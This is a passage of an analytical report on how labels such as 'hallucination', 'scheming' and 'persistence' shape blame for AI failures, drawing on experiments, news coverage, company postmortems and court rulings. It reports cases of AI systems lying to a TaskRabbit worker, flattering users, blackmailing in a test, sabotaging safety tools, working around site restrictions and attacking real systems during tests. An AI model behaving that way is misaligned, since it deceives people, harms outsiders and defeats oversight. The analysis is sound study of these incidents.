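These studies changed the partner and not the wording, so they do not test the labels. They do challenge the assumption that people will use a machine as a scapegoat. Elish described operators taking the blame for automated systems that they barely controlled, and these participants assigned such blame even to themselves. A loan officer in that position might benefit from a report that the AI "hallucinated" an applicant's income, because readers would learn that the fault began with the software.

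### Why the results differ

The main results come from quite different comparisons.

| Experiment | What changed between versions | Result for responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Fausey and Boroditsky | Whether a person or an object was the subject of the harmful action | More blame and higher payments when the person was the subject |
| Petersen and Almor | The account of the AI and of its harmful advice | Nearly equal averages; more blame for the AI among students with little AI experience |
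| Hou and colleagues | Background articles about AI | Moderate evidence of no effect on the developer; inconclusive for the user and the AI in the case of language models |
| Mello and colleagues | How humanlike a home assistant was | More blame for the more humanlike AI |
| *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents* | The description of an AI that gave bad medical advice | No significant effect of the description |

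The results probably differ partly because some researchers reworded the harmful event while others reworded something else. In the candle story, the researchers changed the description of how the fire started. Hou and colleagues changed articles about how AI works, then had everyone judge the same harmful scenarios in the same words. Those scenarios often described the AI as acting, as in the restaurant example, where "the chatbot gives incorrect information". Even people who had just read the plainly worded articles therefore saw the chatbot described this way when they had to decide who was responsible.

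If this explanation is right, "the chatbot hallucinated a dose" in a news report about a poisoning could matter more than years of loose talk about what AI "knows" or "thinks". But the explanation does not account for all the results. The thesis described the adviser that caused the harm in two ways and still found no significant effect. The Dr. A.I. experiment reworded the harmful event and found nearly identical averages across wordings.

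Candles also differ from chatbots in that nobody holds a candle responsible for a fire, so when Mrs Smith is no longer the subject of the sentence, the fire starts to look like an accident. People will hold an AI responsible under either wording, and students gave Dr. A.I. about 49 points even when the text described it as an instrument. In other experiments, people assigned some responsibility to an AI-powered car warning system but none to a mechanical one, although they regarded both as mere tools. Describing an AI as an instrument may not do enough to change how people already think about AI.

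The experiments give some reason to think that humanlike or agentive wording can increase blame for the machine, at least among people who know little about AI. The evidence that it reduces blame for the company is much weaker. It consists of a correlation that cannot show this effect and a statistical model whose published signs do not match its interpretation. By contrast, Hou and colleagues provide moderate evidence that humanlike articles do not change how much responsibility people assign to developers, though they used a coarse measure and articles that were not about accidents.

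### How to test a label

Researchers could easily test the effect of wording directly by telling people about the pharmacy customer who takes a made-up dose and changing only the sentence that describes the failure. One group would read that the pharmacy's chatbot "hallucinated" the dose, another that it "fabricated" the dose, and a third that it "gave a wrong dose." The chatbot is the subject of all three sentences, so any difference in blame would come from the choice of words. A fourth group could read that the pharmacy published a wrong dose generated by its chatbot, which would show whether naming the company affects blame more than avoiding the metaphor does.

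Each participant should rate the developer, the pharmacy, the chatbot and the customer separately, so that blaming one does not mean excusing another. Participants could also decide how much compensation the pharmacy owes, as Fausey and Boroditsky's students did with the restaurant fire. If the ratings varied about as much as they did for Dr. A.I.'s maker, the researchers would need about 330 people per version to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point difference, compared with the roughly 60 per version in the Dr. A.I. experiment.

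It is hard to predict what such a test would find. "Fabricated" suggests an intention to deceive, which "hallucinated" does not, so it might lead people to blame the chatbot more. Marwala's suggested replacement, "data-driven fabrication", could then have the opposite effect to the one he wants. But people have heard about AI hallucinations for years and may take the word to mean only "false output", in which case replacing it with "error" would change little. "Cheating" and "scheming" have kept more of their ordinary moral meaning, so they seem more likely to affect whom people blame.

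A single session would also miss any effect that builds up with repeated exposure. Hou and colleagues point out that small effects might accumulate this way, or matter because so many people read about AI. To test whether effects build up, researchers could send volunteers a weekly digest of AI news for several months, using "hallucination" in one group's digest and "error" in the other's, and then ask both groups about a failure described in the same words.

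## How news coverage has used the labels

Journalists probably describe AI in human terms less often than the critics' complaints suggest. Researchers who have counted such language in thousands of articles find it in a minority of sentences. But they mostly count verbs such as "thinks" and "says", and none of them reports how often journalists use the four labels or whom journalists blame when they do. Two widely reported episodes are more informative about blame, because readers can compare the stories with what happened.

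### What researchers have counted

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles published by 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites in the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after it. They used software to label the role of each phrase in its sentence, then picked out sentences in which "AI" filled a role that normally belongs to a person, such as speaker or believer. These made up 3.22% of the sentences mentioning AI before the launch and 2.33% afterwards.

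The percentage of human-like sentences fell after the launch, but their average number a month rose from 190 to 1,011 because there was much more news about AI, with the monthly average rising from 132 articles to 842. Part of the fall in the percentage reflects a fad, since more than a fifth of the earlier sentences were about celebrities' faces, along the lines of "Here's what AI thinks she'll look like at 50". The search also required the word "AI", so it would have missed "ChatGPT claimed".

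Two members of the team sorted samples of these sentences by hand and agreed on only 65% of the earlier ones and 59.5% of the later ones. The member with a background in computer science more often considered a phrase an ordinary technical term when the social scientist thought it gave a machine human traits, so any count of human-like wording depends partly on who does the counting.

Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, put borderline cases in a separate category. They found 756 claims in 49 articles from the BBC, *The New York Times* and *The Register*. Of these, 17.2% used ambiguous wording, such as a model that "learnt" something, and 7.3% used explicit wording, such as a model that "understands". Human-like language of either kind appeared in 43 of the 49 articles (88%) but in only about a quarter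 of the claims, so it seems much more common when measured by article than by claim.

The study most relevant to blame, Nguyen and Wischnewski's *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* (2026), distinguishes presenting a model as an agent from describing it in mental terms. It started with 18,032 articles that 15 outlets published between 2022 and 2024, and found 1,631 that were mainly about language models. In that group, 742 articles (45.5%) presented the model as an agent, but only 144 (8.8%) also described it in mental terms. Several of the experiments on blame changed both features at once, so they tested a combination that is fairly rare in the news.

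Nguyen and Wischnewski also found that some writers used human-like wording to attack chatbots, for example by calling them "bullshitters". The use of mental terms varied by outlet but not by region, and explicit denials of agency appeared in only about 6% of the sentences with a language model as the subject. Belošević (2026), in *Narrative construction of "AI" through anthropomorphising language in German public discourse*, analysed 41,358 sentences from German-language newspapers, technology blogs and other websites. Wording that presented AI as an agent was again the most common kind, and newspapers became the main source of human-like language after ChatGPT's launch.

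Nguyen and Wischnewski's analysis of which words appear in similar contexts comes closest to a finding about one of the four labels. "Hallucination" was close to Bard and Gemini, Google's chatbots, whereas ChatGPT was closer to words about education. Reporters may therefore have associated hallucination with Google's products in particular, but the analysis does not show whether they held Google responsible.

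Few researchers have directly coded whom news stories hold responsible. *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) examined whom *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* held responsible for creating and solving the ethical problems of generative AI. The newspapers assigned responsibility to society more often than to individuals. That distinction is too broad to test the critics' claim, which is about how often a story blames the developer.

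Ryazanov and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they classified sentences about danger by hand. The share that presented AI as the source of the danger rose from 35% to 64% by one reader's count and from 31% to 67.5% by the other's. Much of the increase came from stories about fraud and abuse, in which a person used AI to do harm.

Even a perfect count of the labels could not show that they changed readers' minds or caused a story's slant. A reporter who already thinks a system is dangerous may choose the word "schemed" for that reason and would probably have written much the same story without it.

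### The TaskRabbit worker

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card, a document about the model's risks. The card summarised a test by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that had examined the model before its release. Boing Boing (2023) reproduced the steps. GPT-4 messages a worker on TaskRabbit for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. The worker asks, laughing, whether it is a robot. The model, "when prompted to reason out loud", concludes that it should hide that it is a robot and make up an excuse. It then claims to have a vision impairment.

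The log that the Alignment Research Center later published in *The TaskRabbit example* includes many details missing from this summary. In their prompt, the researchers told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a human to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves them for a fee. The prompt also supplied a TaskRabbit login, a debit card with $250 on it and a fake name, Mary Brown. The model could not browse the web, so it wrote commands such as "click on Log in", and a researcher carried them out and described the resulting page in text.

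The worker opened the account without asking awkward questions. When the model tried to log in to check it, another CAPTCHA appeared, and the model decided to pass the puzzle to a copy of itself. The researcher replaced that reasoning with a line saying that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model went back to TaskRabbit, and the worker solved the puzzle. The login page then produced another one, but before the model sent it, the worker asked whether it was a robot. The model lied, though nobody told it to at that point. The worker then gave it an answer to the CAPTCHA, but the puzzle had expired by the time the model submitted it, and the researcher ended the test.

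A human typed every command in the episode and could have stopped at any time, but most retellings presented GPT-4 as the main actor. Vice wrote that GPT-4 had "tricked, or actively deceived, a real human" to "get what it wanted done". Futurism's *No, I'm not a robot* called the episode "a terrifying example of an algorithm being able to escape human control".

Gizmodo's headline *ChatGPT Impersonated a Blind Person to Fool a Taskrabbit* doesn't mention the researchers who ran the test, while its *ChatGPT Can Lie on TaskRabbit* says that researchers "used" GPT-4 to pretend to be blind. The second version makes the researchers' role clearer, but it could suggest that they had planned the lie.

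The first reporters could hardly have mentioned the login or the researcher's hint, because OpenAI's description began with the model messaging the worker. That description already presented the model as the one acting, and Vice did warn that some details were unclear. Later writers have less of an excuse, but the blog post *Modern-day Ghost Stories* quotes one who still found it "most frightening" that the model could hire a human and then lie about it.

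Another post on the same blog, *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, goes to the other extreme and blames the researcher for the lie. It argues that a fair tester would have restarted the test when the model lost track of what it could do. Without the researcher's hint, the worker might well never have asked whether the model was a robot. But the hint was about who could solve the puzzle, not what to tell the worker, so the model came up with the lie itself.

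A report that names the humans involved can still give a poor account of what they did. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists OpenAI and the researchers as the deployers. But it files the case under "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", even though the researchers had written the goal into the prompt.

### The Grok "apology"

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on Musk's social network, X. In late December 2025 users began asking it to undress women and children in photographs. It then posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, according to estimates reported by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.

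One user told Grok to write a "heartfelt apology note" about an image of two young girls. The resulting letter expressed deep regret, admitted "a failure in safeguards" and said that xAI was reviewing the matter. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) pointed out that Grok also produced "a defiant non-apology" when someone asked for one, dismissing the image as "just pixels". Reuters, in a story carried by Deccan Herald, quoted other replies in which Grok wrote that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them".

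xAI had announced nothing of the kind. When Reuters asked for comment, the company sent its stock reply, "Legacy Media Lies". According to Ball (2026), in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, Reuters nevertheless treated Grok's text as a statement, and other outlets apparently adapted the Reuters story.

Some news outlets wrote about Grok as if it were a person with a conscience. Newsweek and The Hill both wrote in headlines that Grok "apologizes", The Hill in *Musk's AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls*. In *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors*, CBS News reported that Grok had "acknowledged" the lapses and called this an "admission". Other outlets attributed the chatbot's words to its owners. A Guardian subheading began "xAI says it is working to improve systems", and a Daily Beast headline read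 *Elon Musk's X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images*.

Molloy (2026), in *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, calls such language "a gift to tech companies" because the chatbot takes the blame while the executives escape scrutiny. That is a fair description of "Grok apologizes". But naming the company only helps if the claim is true, and the versions that named it were arguably more favorable to it, since they credited it with admitting fault and starting repairs when it had done neither in public.

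"Hallucination," one of the disputed labels, would have improved these stories. No company announcement supported Grok's claim about urgent fixes, so the claim was a hallucination by the usual definition. Readers would have known not to rely on it if headlines had said that Grok hallucinated a promise from xAI, instead of using "Grok says."

Some reporters made the mistake even when they knew where the text came from. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) explained that a user had requested the apology and that xAI had not posted it, but also said that Grok had "admitted" to making the images. The Hill mentioned the request too, but under a headline about an apology. Ball concedes that Tech Policy Press, which published his article, had made the same mistake.

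When X finally responded officially, on 3 January, it blamed users rather than the chatbot or itself. According to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026), X's safety team did not apologize for what Grok could do, and warned users that they could lose their accounts and face legal consequences if they asked for illegal images. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.) Those users did deserve blame. But even without a metaphor, the statement left out the people who had built a tool that did as the users asked and published the results.

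There is little sign that the "apology" headlines protected the company from officials. Many of the headlines mentioned Musk. Within days, Malaysia's communications regulator was investigating both X and its users and planned to summon a company representative, and a Brazilian lawmaker had reported Grok and X to federal prosecutors (Fortune, 2026). The headlines may still have given ordinary readers the impression that xAI was dealing with the problem, but nobody seems to have tested this.

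### Corrections and style rules

Reuters changed its headline and added reporting to its story. Techdirt wrote on 7 January that most of the other misleading headlines were still online. After X announced limits on Grok's images, Reuters took a better approach. Nine of its reporters tested the chatbot with prompts, and Reuters reported that it still produced sexualised images, even after they warned it that the people pictured were vulnerable. A chatbot's output is good evidence of how the product behaves, though very poor evidence of what its maker intends to do about it. The story also said that X and xAI had not addressed detailed questions.

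Written advice on this had been available to journalists for more than two years. In August 2023 the Associated Press, a news agency whose stylebook many newsrooms follow, told writers to avoid language that gives AI systems human characteristics, and to remember that the people who build them have their own biases and aims. Meir, in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, adds that coverage should try to show who makes money from the tools. This advice would have ruled out "Grok apologizes", but not "xAI says it is working to improve systems", which attributes nothing human to a machine. To avoid the second, journalists needed to follow the older rule of finding out who wrote a statement before quoting it.

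The Associated Press makes an exception for "hallucination". PMJA's *Near Now AI Vocabulary*, a glossary for public-media journalists, quotes the AP stylebook as saying that an AI hallucinates when it "produces falsehoods or inaccurate or illogical information". The stylebook is stricter with some other jargon. *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) reports that the May 2026 edition tells writers to explain what an "AI agent" is for and to use "vibe coding", slang for getting AI to help write software, only in quotations. By the same standard, a reporter could usually say what the chatbot got wrong instead of writing that it "hallucinated".

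Even specialists find such habits hard to break. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, told Ball that she searches her drafts for every "AI" to check that she has not used it as a noun. Molloy's remedy is easier to apply on a deadline. When a company answers questions about its product with an insult, reporters can make that answer the story, under a headline such as "xAI Responds to CSAM Reports With 'Legacy Media Lies'".

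## How AI companies describe their own systems' failures

When reporters asked xAI about Grok's images, the company replied with an insult. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, often publish accounts of what went wrong. These accounts are a good test of the charge that companies pick labels that excuse them, because the company chooses every word. In the accounts from 2025 and 2026, the model is nearly always the subject of the sentence that describes the harm, but the cause the companies give is usually something people did.

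### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI published an explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a much longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

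According to the May post, OpenAI trains the model by rewarding its answers based on several signals, such as whether they are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

Some invented numbers show how this could go wrong. Suppose a user describes a hopeless business plan. OpenAI's main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the thumbs signal gives the frank answer 4 and the flattering one 9. If the thumbs signal counts for 10% of the total score, the frank answer scores higher, 7.6 to 6.3. If it counts for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.4. OpenAI believes that something like this happened, and that the update as a whole weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Changes to the model's memory and to how fresh its data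 was may also have contributed, although each change had looked beneficial by itself.

OpenAI then had three chances to catch the problem before launch:

- Its standard test questions gave good results, but none of them tested for sycophancy.
- It gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This was a poor check on a model that had just learned from users' approval, since people who reward flattery with a thumbs-up will probably also enjoy it in a trial.
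- Its expert testers spent time talking to the model, and some said that it "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI had to choose between the numbers and the testers, and it went with the numbers. "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call", it wrote.

The title of the May post names a human vice, sycophancy, and its opening paragraph says that the model "aimed to please the user". But when the post explains the causes, the subject is mostly "we". It says that OpenAI changed the rewards, lacked a test for sycophancy and decided to launch. The April post is similar but vaguer, saying "we focused too much on short-term feedback". Anyone who read past the title could easily tell that OpenAI was at fault.

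In the posts, OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to treat problems such as hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch. It had previously used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. The April post offered users more control, including a choice of personalities, which leaves part of the fix to them.

Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, called OpenAI's April post "relatively thin" (Willison, 2025) but was delighted with the May post, which he compared to a good postmortem, the account engineers write after a service breaks down. In a thread about the April post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a user of OpenAI's forum complained that it sidestepped the main problem and that there was "no accountability". That complaint is reasonable about the April post but much less so about the May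 one.

The May post takes responsibility for the failure, but calling the problem a "blind spot" makes an avoidable mistake sound like a surprise. Sharma and colleagues had shown in 2023 that human ratings tend to favour agreement. OpenAI admits that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but its launch process included no test for it.

Outsiders sometimes describe a failure in more human terms than the company does. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode defines a sycophantic model as one that "single-mindedly" pursues human approval, which is how Cotra described her imaginary Sycophants. OpenAI explained the episode without assuming that the model had such a motive.

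### Alarming words for laboratory results

OpenAI's work with Apollo Research on scheming, published in September 2025, fits less well with the idea that companies look for excuses. In its post *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, OpenAI compared a scheming model to a stock trader who breaks the law to make more money and covers his tracks. It attributed scheming to training that makes models trade off competing objectives. Its remedy was to teach models to reason about written rules against covert action before they act.

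The same post acknowledged that current models have little opportunity to do serious harm by scheming, and that the most common failures are simple ones, such as pretending to have finished a task. The word "scheming" seems much more alarming than those failures warrant. A company that wanted to play them down could have called them "incomplete task reporting".

Anthropic has explained its choice of some alarming terms. In a pilot report on the risks of its models, Anthropic (2025) used "sabotage" for autonomous actions that could contribute to a later catastrophe, to distinguish them from "misalignment", a broader term that also covers sycophancy and writing code that merely passes the tests. On its alignment blog, Anthropic uses "agentic misalignment" for cases in which a model pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions. It says these cases, such as an agent hiding a code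 change, give developers something concrete to measure and guard against.

Anthropic's language about reward hacking is plainer. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5 puts "reward hack" in quotation marks and explains it as finding shortcuts to complete tests. A month later the company published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, about an experimental model, trained on real coding tasks from Claude's development, that began to sabotage safety tools. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* says in its headline that the AI was "hiding dangerous intent", and adds that nobody had trained or instructed the model to do these things. It is true that nobody set out to teach sabotage, but the paper's title attributes the behaviour to reward hacking in a kind of training that the company uses.

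One of Anthropic's explanations shifts blame away from the company. Anthropic investigated why Claude "chose to blackmail" a fictional employee in an experiment. It concluded that the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. That may well be correct, but Anthropic chose to train Claude on that text.

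### Real targets in simulated attacks

Axios reported on 30 July 2026 that some of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*). Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet.

By 9 September Anthropic had found a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) says the tests told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, although a "misconfiguration" had put it online. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same partner. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software,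 and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

The Next Web wrote that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". A misconfiguration seems to excuse the model, and it spreads the blame between Anthropic and its partner. But an experiment reported by Anthropic undercuts this excuse. When Anthropic edited one of the transcripts to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic concluded that Claude's actions "were misaligned", although within "a narrow scope", because the models pursued no aim beyond the exercises they had been given, sometimes tried to stop the task, and never tried to hide what they had done.

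In this case, Anthropic admits more by calling the model "misaligned" than by citing a "misconfiguration", because a partner can misconfigure a test, but only the developer can produce a misaligned Claude. Critics of anthropomorphism might object that "misaligned" puts the fault in the model, but this excuses Anthropic only if readers forget that Anthropic trained it.

The promised remedies dealt with both causes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for a model trying to escape a test or unexpectedly getting internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also searched its recent tests for other misconfigurations and found several that models had used, though none had led to a break-in outside the test environment.

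In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 test runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls this behaviour "unsanctioned actions". It notes that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access, as was then its standard practice, and that the model ran without the usual cyber safeguards.

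### The false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, covers less serious behaviour. It lists four kinds: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic said that the real-world impact was minimal and that it was publishing the cases because it believes in being transparent about what its models do.

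"Unintended model actions" is a bland title that first tells readers Anthropic did not intend the actions listed. The list itself is blunter, because Claude is the subject of every item, including one in which it submits a form "when it should not have".

Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task as given. Persistence is usually a compliment, and customers want an agent that doesn't give up at the first error message, so the word makes a fault sound like too much of a good quality. Of all the companies' terms, this one best fits the critics' charge. But it also helps readers predict that the problem will occur when something blocks the agent's way.

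It does not fit the best-known case very well. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on a test that required it to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips. The model wrote that it might have information. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), it added, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". The model left the name and contact fields empty. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to police.

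Nothing in that account suggests that the site had blocked the model. Somebody at Anthropic had set up a test in which a model could fill in forms on real websites chosen at random, and it filled one in. Fortune writes that the model "was tasked with" this work, a passive that leaves out who assigned it. Anthropic conceded that its test setup might have contributed. According to a summary of the report on PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean developers' forum, Anthropic thought clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures, but added that the model also has to cope with ambiguous instructions because real users give them every day. The company said it was changing its training, and it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring.

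The headlines varied widely. Prokerala kept Anthropic's phrase "unintended actions". Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, stayed fairly close to the company's account. Moon (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, was harsher, though exploiting a flaw to run commands on a server is roughly what most people mean by breaking in. Only Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, attached the failure to the company's name without mentioning a model.

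The police were the least distracted by any of this. Their statement described "an AI system presenting fabricated information" as if it came from a person who knew about a homicide, which is agentive wording. But their demands were for Anthropic. It "must strengthen its safeguards", they said, and they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". By the dates in Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip. It then waited until 7 October to tell the police, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip*, which was another nine days. (Landymore gives 8 October.)

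The first sentence of Landymore's Futurism article says that the model submitted a bogus tip "in a blunder the department called 'unacceptable'". The police had used that word for the company's delay, in a complaint that the article quotes correctly. The article's first sentence does shift blame from a developer to its machine, but the journalist made that shift, and did so without using any of the disputed labels.

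Anthropic's description of the failure does not seem to have helped the company much. Police officials met its representatives (Rosenberg, 2026, *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police*), and the White House turned its attention to AI companies, not to Claude.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

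The two descriptions are compatible but give readers quite different impressions. "Fell short of standards" could refer to almost anything, while "deception" gives some idea of what a customer might have encountered. The company's phrase is more comfortable, but it also draws attention to a standard that OpenAI had set and chose to apply. In May 2025 OpenAI had promised to let problems such as deception block a launch, and this time a model's behaviour did stop one.

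### Do companies prefer labels that excuse them?

| Document | Name for the failure | Who or what does the harm | Stated cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Sycophancy | GPT-4o | OpenAI gave too much weight to short-term feedback | Restore the old version, revise training, give users more control |
| OpenAI, May 2025 | Sycophancy | GPT-4o | OpenAI changed the rewards, had no test for sycophancy and overrode testers' doubts | Test for sycophancy and let bad behaviour block a launch |
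| OpenAI, on its work with Apollo, September 2025 | Scheming | Models | Training that makes models trade off competing objectives | Teach models to reason about rules against covert action |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Unauthorised access; misaligned actions | Claude | A misconfigured test, though Claude also attacked when the simulation was less believable | Block escape attempts and alert a person |
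| Anthropic, October 2026 | Unintended model actions; "persistence" | Claude | Claude works around restrictions; some test instructions were unclear | Change training and cut live internet access in internal evaluations |

All five documents make the model the subject of some sentences, but each also gives a cause that involves training or testing, which people control. The simple version of the critics' claim, that companies use these labels in place of an explanation, is false of the GPT-4o posts and at best half true of the others.

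A more cynical reading is that the alarming labels are advertising. Saying that a model can scheme implies that it is clever, and customers may pay for cleverness. Frightening words may also encourage governments to pass rules that only large companies can afford to follow. This is possible, but it is hard to test alongside the first charge, because if "persistence" is evidence of making excuses and "scheming" is evidence of boasting, no choice of words could count in a company's favour.

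In these examples, "scheming", "sabotage" and "agentic misalignment" mostly describe experiments and future risks, whereas "unintended", "unsanctioned" and "persistence" describe things that happened to real outsiders. This pattern would be worth checking in a larger sample. A company worried about its reputation or lawsuits would be likely to choose words this way, but so would careful researchers, who can define a behaviour before they design an experiment to provoke it but need a broad, neutral term for a mixed set of accidents. GPT-4o is an exception, since OpenAI used an unflattering word for a product that hundreds of millions of people were using. It had little choice by then, because people were already calling the model sycophantic, as the April post acknowledges.

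A handful of published documents cannot show why the companies chose these words. The sample also makes the industry look better than it is, because it comes from two companies that write long explanations and leaves out any company that says nothing. An earlier draft of the October report that used a different term for "persistence", together with the comments of whoever changed it, would be better evidence.

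## What courts have done with the labels

Courts decide who pays for a failure, so their rulings show whether blame falls where critics fear it will. They have made lawyers pay for citations that chatbots invented and an airline pay for its chatbot's bad advice. OpenAI defeated a defamation claim, partly because it had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes. The judges relied on rules much older than chatbots, and neither the best-known ruling against lawyers nor the one against the airline uses the word "hallucination".

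### Lawyers and invented cases

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. Steven Schwartz, one of his lawyers, asked ChatGPT for precedents that would counter this argument, and it produced several that did not exist. In March 2023 his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the document that cited them, without reading any of the cases.

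In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge Castel (2023) fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He also made them write to Mata and to every judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. Castel wrote that ChatGPT "fabricated" the cases and that, when Schwartz asked for more, "the chatbot complied by making them up". Critics worry about sentences like these, which describe the machine as the one acting, but Castel still held the lawyers responsible.

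He could not have fined OpenAI in that proceeding anyway, because OpenAI had not certified anything under Rule 11 of the federal court rules. Under that rule, a lawyer who files a document certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. Rule 11 is a little like the aviation rules that make the pilot responsible. But the operators Elish describes often had little control over the accident, whereas Schwartz admitted that he knew of free websites where he could have looked up a citation.

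Because Castel had raised the question of sanctions himself, he had to find bad faith, not just carelessness. LoDuca had checked nothing and, to get more time, had lied to the court that he was going on holiday. Schwartz had searched for one of the cases, failed to find it and kept quiet. Castel wrote that the record would look "quite different" if, soon after Avianca questioned the cases, the lawyers had admitted what they had done.

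Schwartz tried to blame ChatGPT. He first said that it had "assured the reliability of its content". He later said he had come to suspect that it was answering "without regard for the truth", which is close to Frankfurt's definition of bullshit. The second description may well be more accurate, but Castel treated the change of story as further evidence of bad faith.

Schwartz also said that he "could not fathom" ChatGPT inventing several cases. Castel did not believe him, and a lawyer would find it much harder to make that claim today. Anyone who has heard of AI hallucinations knows that citations need checking, so the familiar label probably makes an unchecked citation look worse.

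Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* lists rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, usually fake citations. It grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill (2026). The list grew by about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and has grown by about five a day since.

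eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the growth, because a better search would also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. That is a fair point about Charlotin's searching. It does not rule out that judges and opposing lawyers have become better at spotting fake cases, since a fake that nobody noticed in 2023 would not appear in any ruling.

The database includes Mata v. Avianca even though Judge Castel never used the word "hallucination", so its total doesn't measure how often judges use the label or whether they accept it as an excuse.

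Some new rules make the label irrelevant. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a court rule that requires filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer breaks this rule by citing a case that does not exist, whether a chatbot hallucinated it or a colleague made it up. Lawyers who pay for specialist software still need to check. The library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools designed to look up real documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

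Lawyers writing about other lawyers can use the label more gently than judges do. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Addresses AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026) describes a July 2026 ruling, *Leiske v. Kidd*, as a cautionary tale about AI hallucinations and deliberately omits the names of the lawyers and their firm, though readers could presumably find them in the ruling.

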